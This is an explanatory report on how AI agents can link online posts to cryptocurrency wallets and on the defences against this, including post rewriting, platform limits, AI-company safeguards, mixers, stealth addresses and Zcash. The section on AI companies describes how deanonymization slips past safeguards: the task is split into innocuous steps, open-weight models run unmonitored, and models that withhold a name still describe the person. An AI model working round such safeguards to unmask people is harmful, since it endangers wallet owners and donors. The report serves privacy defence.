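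The $20,000 and the number of rich wallets are invented for the example. More seriously, the example assumes that every match between an account and a wallet is correct and free, but nobody has measured how often such matches are right. A phisher who acts on a wrong match wastes one message, while a violent attacker wastes a crew's wages, risks prison, and endangers someone who may have nothing to hand over.

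### Crimes attributed to AI deanonymization

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a crime in which AI identified the victim by deanonymizing a wallet. Faridi (2026), in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime*, reports that TRM Labs scored the use of AI in crypto crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. The score covers AI use in crypto crime generally, so its rise doesn't show that criminals are using AI to identify wallet owners.

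The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Police and journalists often can't say how an attacker chose a victim, and the recipient of a convincing phishing message can't tell whether the sender used an AI agent, a leaked database or both. But criminals may not have needed AI yet, because they have had easier ways to find victims, including through stolen customer lists and owners who reveal their own wealth.

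### Tracing thieves and exposing donors

The same public ledger helps victims of these crimes, because thieves have to move what they steal. Chainalysis found that some violent attackers send the money to an exchange without trying to hide it, so police can ask the exchange for the account holder's name. Other thieves use services that swap coins or move them between blockchains. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialized networks that offer money laundering as a service.

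Chainalysis now also offers AI agents for investigators. Cheaper tracing might particularly help people whose losses were too small to justify a long investigation. French prosecutors reported about 200 arrests and 88 indictments over crypto-related violence by mid-2026, though it isn't clear how many relied on tracing. Lopp found evidence that the attackers had faced justice in only about 60% of the cases on his list.

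Other people also have legitimate reasons to identify a wallet's owner. A tax authority may be looking for undeclared income, and someone going through a divorce may suspect that their spouse has hidden savings in crypto.

Some owners have equally good reasons to stay unnamed. Al Jawaheri and colleagues linked Bitcoin users to services they had paid, including Silk Road and WikiLeaks. The method works as well on donors as on drug buyers. A donation to an opposition group may be legal when made but dangerous after a change of government, and the donor can't remove it from the ledger. Half of Ordekian and colleagues' interviewees, especially those in financially unstable countries, used crypto as an alternative way to pay, so giving it up may not be easy for them.

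Restricting identification to the authorities wouldn't fully protect such people. Ordekian and colleagues found news reports of five attacks that involved corrupt law enforcement officers, and the files behind the French wave allegedly came from a tax official who had access to them through work.

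## Which protections break which link

An attacker needs every link between someone's posts and their wallets, so the owner can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. The easiest link to break depends on the owner. People who discuss crypto under their own names, for example, have to keep their posts from leading to a wallet, or keep that wallet from leading to the one that holds their savings.

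### Keeping an account apart from a name

Using a different username on each site is the easiest protection. If a trader uses the same unusual username on a crypto forum and on a photography site that shows their real name, anyone can connect the two with an ordinary search. Different usernames wouldn't have protected the people in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, though, because the researchers removed usernames and links before running the LLMs.

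The number of posts matters as well as their content. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an attacker tried to identify who wrote Reddit comments. The right author was among the attacker's top eight guesses 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16. Dropping an account after a few posts may therefore protect its owner better than years of careful posting under one name, but people have little reason to trust a trader whose account is always new.

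### Rewriting posts with an LLM

Owners can also have an LLM rewrite their posts to disguise their style. Ma and colleagues tested this on 250 Reddit users. The attacker had to match one set of each user's posts to a second set by the same user. With eight unedited posts in each set, the right user was always among the eight best matches.

The researchers then had an LLM write several versions of each post and chose the combination that made a user's two sets look unlike each other and similar to other people's. With one post per set, the right person was among the top eight candidates 2.9% of the time, no better than the 3.2% expected from guessing (8 out of 250). The protection was weaker with more posts. In a similar test on 250 bloggers with 16 posts per set, the right person was in the top eight 61% of the time, compared with 84% and 94% for two older tools that rewrite each post separately.

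The method works best when applied to a whole post history at once, but someone with an established account has already published most of theirs. It also preserves the meaning of each post, so an agent that builds a profile from facts could still learn that the author is a nurse in Melbourne.

Wen and Li measured how well edited text holds up against agents that can search the web. They used 143 of their synthetic interviews, all of which at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified before any editing:

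| Change to the text | Identified, average of 12 set-ups | Identified by the best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Remove phrases that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The right-hand column matters more because an attacker can choose the best model. Even after the strongest edits, that attacker could identify more than half of the people. The rates would be lower for a random group, as the researchers chose interviews that agents could identify, about people with public web pages.

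Masking names helps little because an ordinary phrase, such as a job description with a project and a date, can identify someone without naming anything. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in 12 text anonymization tools. After the tools edited the text, the average risk of identification was 44% when personal details had appeared in a standard form and 69% when they had appeared in unusual ways. Most of the tools did nothing about details that the text only implied.

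False details worked better, stopping every set-up on 44 of Wen and Li's 143 interviews. But several of the stronger models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept their original candidate. Wen and Li also warn that if a defence leads the attacker to an unrelated person, that person is harmed instead.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports a much better result from using an agent's explanation of how it identified an author to decide what to rewrite. After the rewriting, the attack did little better than chance when it had a list of suspects, and succeeded about 1% of the time without one. But an owner can't know which agent an attacker will use, and a different one might rely on clues that the rewriting left in.

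At the other extreme, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, found that rewriting had a negligible effect. They studied what happens when people switch to a service that hides their identity from a chatbot company, and the company tries to match their new, anonymous conversations to earlier ones stored under their names. The company could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of programmers and up to 10% of general chatbot users, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of the people it had no record of. The figure for programmers is rough because there were only about 30 of them to find. Rewriting probably failed because people kept asking about the same things.

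This study also suggests that using a commercial chatbot to rewrite posts carries its own risk, because the company receives both the original and rewritten posts, usually through an account in the user's name. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over people's most sensitive chats. A model that runs on the wallet owner's computer avoids this risk.

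### Limits on scraping and bulk export

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how much user data a program can request, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They say this "may reduce the severity of these attacks", but they didn't test it.

Platform limits on access to posts would mainly hinder the bulk pipeline, which needs the posts of thousands of candidates. They would do less to stop an agent investigating one account, because it reads no more than a curious visitor would. Platforms also have good reasons to leave some access open. For example, Ma and colleagues used Reddit's official interface to collect 103,587 posts, the latest from March 2026, for research on protecting privacy.

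### What AI companies can block

An AI company can train its models to refuse to identify people, and it can watch for customers who try. According to *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, models typically rejected only explicit requests to unmask an author. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both measures because their attack consists of ordinary tasks such as summarizing, searching and ranking, which a recruiter might also use an LLM for when comparing job applicants. Ko and colleagues also studied agents that identify people as a by-product of harmless-looking analysis. In those cases the user never asks for a name, so there is no obvious request to refuse.

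Wen and Li tested a simple safeguard, instructing the model not to identify the interviewee. This cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any edit to the text did. Two set-ups stopped naming people altogether, but Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

When a model followed the instruction and withheld the name, its searches had already found it in 37% of cases. In 58%, the answer still described the person, often with a job and an institution, which might be enough for the user to identify them. The instruction is also useful only when somebody other than the attacker controls it, such as a company that offers a tool for analyzing interviews. An attacker with direct access to the model would leave it out.

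AI companies' safeguards will stop some casual misuse but few determined attackers, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where nobody monitors it. Two of Wen and Li's five most accurate set-ups used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

The companies' rules differ, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly forbids using its products to unmask people "from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. This presumably covers activity on a blockchain. The policy makes exceptions for journalism and authorized security research, provided they don't serve one of the forbidden purposes. A reporter could therefore ask the same question about a wallet as a thief without breaking the rules. Anthropic says it monitors use and may restrict or close violators' accounts, but it can't always tell why someone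 wants to identify a wallet's owner.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, don't mention pseudonymous accounts, but they forbid customers to aggregate or profile "individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". The name behind a wallet probably counts as private information, but a customer could argue that the ledger and the posts were both public. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five AI companies in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness and detail. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their policies.

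### Keeping posts apart from a wallet

Owners have the most control over the link between posts and wallet. The attack that Smirnov and colleagues studied doesn't work on people who reveal nothing about their transactions. Those who want to discuss their trades can leave out the most identifying clues, which are exact amounts and pictures of shortened addresses. Being vague about time also helps, because on average about 16 times as many Ethereum accounts fit the month of a transaction as fit the day.

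Smirnov and colleagues suggest a browser extension or wallet plug-in that would scan a post for risky details. They also suggest that wallets warn users who copy a transaction's identifier, because it leads straight to the transaction on the ledger. They didn't build or test either. An LLM could do the scanning, though the one they used on real tweets often missed clues that people had found.

A scanner that judged each post alone would also miss weak clues that single out an account only in combination. A more useful tool would, like an attacker, combine the draft with the user's earlier posts and search the ledger for matching addresses. It would then report how many it found.

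Owners can also limit what a successful match reveals by keeping a separate address for the trades they post about. An attacker who identifies that address sees those trades but not the owner's savings. If the owner funds it from an existing address, though, anyone can see the payment on the ledger. Funding it with a withdrawal from an exchange hides the connection from the public, but not from the exchange.

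### Why the past stays public

None of this protects someone who has already posted too much. Deleting a post removes it from one website, but copies may survive in search engines, archives and research collections. For example, the blog posts Ma and colleagues used come from a collection of 681,288 that researchers gathered in August 2004. People were still running experiments on those posts in 2026.

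Transactions are even harder to remove. Each new block of transactions contains a fingerprint of the previous block. If someone altered an old payment, its block would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next one, and the other computers that store the ledger would reject the altered copy. The owner can move the coins, but this adds another public entry without removing the old one.

A fresh start therefore requires a new account, a new address and a way to fund that address without a visible payment from the old one. Several tools try to make this kind of funding possible.

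### How mixers work

Privacy tools hide different parts of a payment:

| Method | What the ledger still shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| New address, funded from the old one | Both addresses and the payment between them | Nothing |
| Mixer | Deposits and withdrawals, with times and amounts | Which deposit paid for which withdrawal |
| Stealth address | The sender, the amount and a one-time receiving address | Who the recipient is |
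| Shielded Zcash payment | That a payment took place, and when | The sender, recipient and amount |

Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer on Ethereum, works roughly like this:

1. Alice's software creates a secret random number and calculates a fingerprint from it. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the secret.
2. She sends exactly 1 ether to the mixer together with the fingerprint, which the mixer adds to a public list.
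3. She waits while other people make identical deposits.
4. She submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind one fingerprint on the list without revealing which one.
5. The mixer pays 1 ether to her new address. It also records a one-time code derived from her secret, so she can't withdraw twice.

If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether and the attacker has no other information, any of them could have made the withdrawal. The attacker would need about ten bits of information to find the right deposit.

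### Whether mixers make linking impossible

Smirnov and colleagues write that mixers such as Tornado Cash "make linkage attacks impossible". This is too strong, even if the cryptography is perfect. Suppose Alice funds a new address through a mixer, uses it to buy 48,213 units of an obscure token, and then posts about the purchase. The methods in their study would find that address as easily as any other. The mixer would keep an attacker from tracing the money back to her old address, but not from linking the new address to her posts.

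Users also make mistakes, and some of these let Béres and colleagues link some early Tornado Cash withdrawals to deposits. If Alice's wallet program sends both of her addresses to the same server, it could also reveal the connection that the mixer hides, but only to whoever runs the server.

Even a careful user's privacy depends on how many other people use the same mixer. Wu and Bear (2026) report in *Crypto privacy after sanctions* that daily transactions on the original version of Tornado Cash fell by 97% after the United States sanctioned it in August 2022. Earlier deposits that nobody has withdrawn still provide some cover, but few people were adding new ones.

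The remaining users were also less varied. The share of depositors who had received their money from an exchange fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. A mixer can make money very hard to trace from the ledger alone, but an attacker can also use the owner's posts to narrow the candidates. If Alice's posts reveal that she bought her ether on an exchange and then mixed it, and 3% of 1,000 depositors did the same, her anonymity set shrinks from 1,000 people to 30.

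### How stealth addresses work

Stealth addresses help people publish a way to be paid, for instance for donations, without exposing every payment they receive. The recipient publishes a pair of public keys, and each sender's wallet uses them to create a new address that only the recipient can spend from.

Suppose Bob has two secret numbers, v for finding payments and s for spending them. He publishes V = vG and S = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. Alice picks her own random number r and publishes R = rG alongside her payment. She and Bob can now calculate the same shared value, and Alice uses it to create a one-time public key, P:

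$$rV=vR=rvG,\qquad h=\text{hash}(rvG),\qquad P=S+hG$$

Alice pays the address for P. Bob's wallet checks each R on the ledger, finds the payment and can spend it with the secret number s + h. Other people know V, S and R but not r or v, so they can't tell that the address is Bob's.

However, Alice knows she paid Bob and can watch where the money goes next. Bob loses the protection if he later sends ten stealth payments to the same exchange deposit address, because that publicly links them to each other.

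### What Zcash hides

Zcash is a cryptocurrency with two kinds of address. Transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's, with everything visible. Shielded payments hide the details in a few steps:

1. The sender's wallet creates a "note" that contains the amount and the recipient. It encrypts the note so that the recipient can read it.
2. The ledger stores a fingerprint of the note.
3. To spend the money, the recipient proves that the note is on the ledger, that they hold its key and that the payment creates no extra coins. The proof reveals neither the note nor the amount.
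4. The recipient also publishes a one-time code that marks the note as spent without showing which note it was.

People can pay each other this way without any of the payments becoming visible. But the amount is visible when coins move between the transparent and shielded sides. If Carol shields 48.213 coins and the same amount appears at another transparent address the next day, an observer will reasonably suspect that both addresses are hers.

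A dispute in December 2025 showed how easily people can misunderstand what Zcash protects. According to The Defiant's *Arkham's 'Misleading' Zcash Tracking Claims Spark Outrage*, Arkham announced that it had identified more than half of Zcash's transactions, "shielded and unshielded", and had labelled 53% of transactions and 37% of balances. Mert Mumtaz, who would later spread the deanonymization preprint, called the announcement clickbait and said that Arkham had achieved nothing against shielded transactions.

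Arkham then clarified that the labelled half didn't include shielded transactions. Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, agreed that the wording was misleading and said Arkham was only tracking wallets that had "opted into public transparency". But The Defiant notes that transactions aren't shielded by default, so some of those users may never have made a choice.

The corrected claim is less alarming but still worrying. Arkham could label about half of the transactions on a blockchain known for privacy because so many people used its transparent side. The figures don't show how many of those labels identify people rather than exchanges.

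Monero, another privacy-focused cryptocurrency, avoids this problem by hiding payments by default. Smirnov and colleagues say that it makes attacks like theirs "completely impossible". This is more convincing than their claim about mixers, because Monero's ledger has no public amounts to compare with a post.

Zcash and Monero owners can still choose to reveal their transactions by sharing a viewing key, which lets an auditor or tax office see payments but not spend the money. Cinal (2026), in *Privacy Coins Under Viewing Key Compromise*, proves that some anonymity survives in Zcash after an owner hands over the key for incoming payments, but finds problems with Monero. A corrupt official could also sell a stored key as easily as a tax file. Cinal also shows that criminals could surrender all their viewing keys and still evade monitoring, so the keys may expose honest users more than dishonest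 ones.

### Privacy tools on Ethereum

Newer tools for Ethereum try to protect ordinary users while keeping stolen money out. Wu and Bear compare two of them, Railgun and Privacy Pools, with the older Tornado Cash, which has no screening. The shares are of transactions in 2025:

| Tool | Launched | Screening | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railgun | July 2021 | Checks deposits on entry | 70% |
| Tornado Cash | August 2019 | None | 25% |
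| Privacy Pools | March 2025 | Checks on withdrawal | 5% |

Railgun checks each deposit against lists of addresses linked to thefts, scams or sanctions, and rejects any matches. Users can later prove to an exchange that their money passed the check, without revealing their other transactions. Privacy Pools accepts every deposit, but users who withdraw must prove that their money came from a deposit that passed screening.

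Both tools depend on outside companies to decide which addresses are suspicious. Those companies rely partly on address clustering, so a clustering mistake could shut out an innocent person. Screening can also leave users fewer people to hide among. In Privacy Pools, a user who withdraws from the approved group can hide only among its members, and the tool doesn't have many users yet.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, is trying to make such tools easier to use through Kohaku, a toolkit for building privacy wallets. Kohaku added Railgun in October 2025, and Wu and Bear report a large jump in Railgun's use that month. Ease of use could matter more than better cryptography, because a wallet that handles addresses and withdrawals automatically leaves less room for user error. It would also attract more users, making each one harder to identify. Few people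 use these tools so far. Wu and Bear cite an analysis in which only 0.013% (about $160 million) of $1.22 trillion in institutional transfers of dollar-linked tokens and similar coins entered privacy tools.

### The legal position of mixers

Using Tornado Cash no longer violates US sanctions in itself. A federal appeals court ruled that the mixer's programs, which nobody can change, weren't "property" that the government could sanction, and the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. Money-laundering laws still apply to people who use it to hide the proceeds of crime.

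Its developers have fared worse. In August 2025, a US jury convicted co-founder Roman Storm over an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charge of money laundering. Helius' *Reclaiming Opacity*, a company essay that strongly favours privacy tools, adds that Dutch authorities arrested another developer, Alexey Pertsev, who was sentenced to more than five years in May 2024. In June 2026, Helius described the legal battle as ongoing.

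These cases concern developers but also affect users. Wu and Bear conclude that the sanctions drove away law-abiding people, while criminals adapted. They cite one estimate that about 70% of Tornado Cash's volume before the sanctions was legitimate, and another that attackers used it in 78% of Ethereum security incidents from the sanctions to mid-2025. A lawful user may now have to explain to an exchange why their coins came from a mixer, which is one reason for Railgun's proofs.

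### Data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with information about identifiable people. Krčo and colleagues explain that data counts as anonymous under the GDPR only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Data without a name is still pseudonymous if somebody can connect it to a person using extra information, and the GDPR still applies to it.

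A wallet address seems to fit that description whenever someone has a realistic way to find its owner. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, this depends partly on the cost and time needed for identification and the technology available. An agent that can investigate an account for a few dollars could therefore bring more addresses under the law, but only if the account also leads to the wallet. Krčo and colleagues note that the UK's data protection regulator already tells organizations to consider LLMs when they assess whether a motivated intruder could identify someone.

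A company that sells the names of wallet owners to customers in Europe would need a lawful reason to process those names, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the owner's. An owner can object to the processing or ask the company to erase the name, but neither right is absolute, and a thief will ignore both. Erasing the name would also leave the transactions on the ledger and any copies of the posts in place, so somebody else could match the wallet to its owner again.
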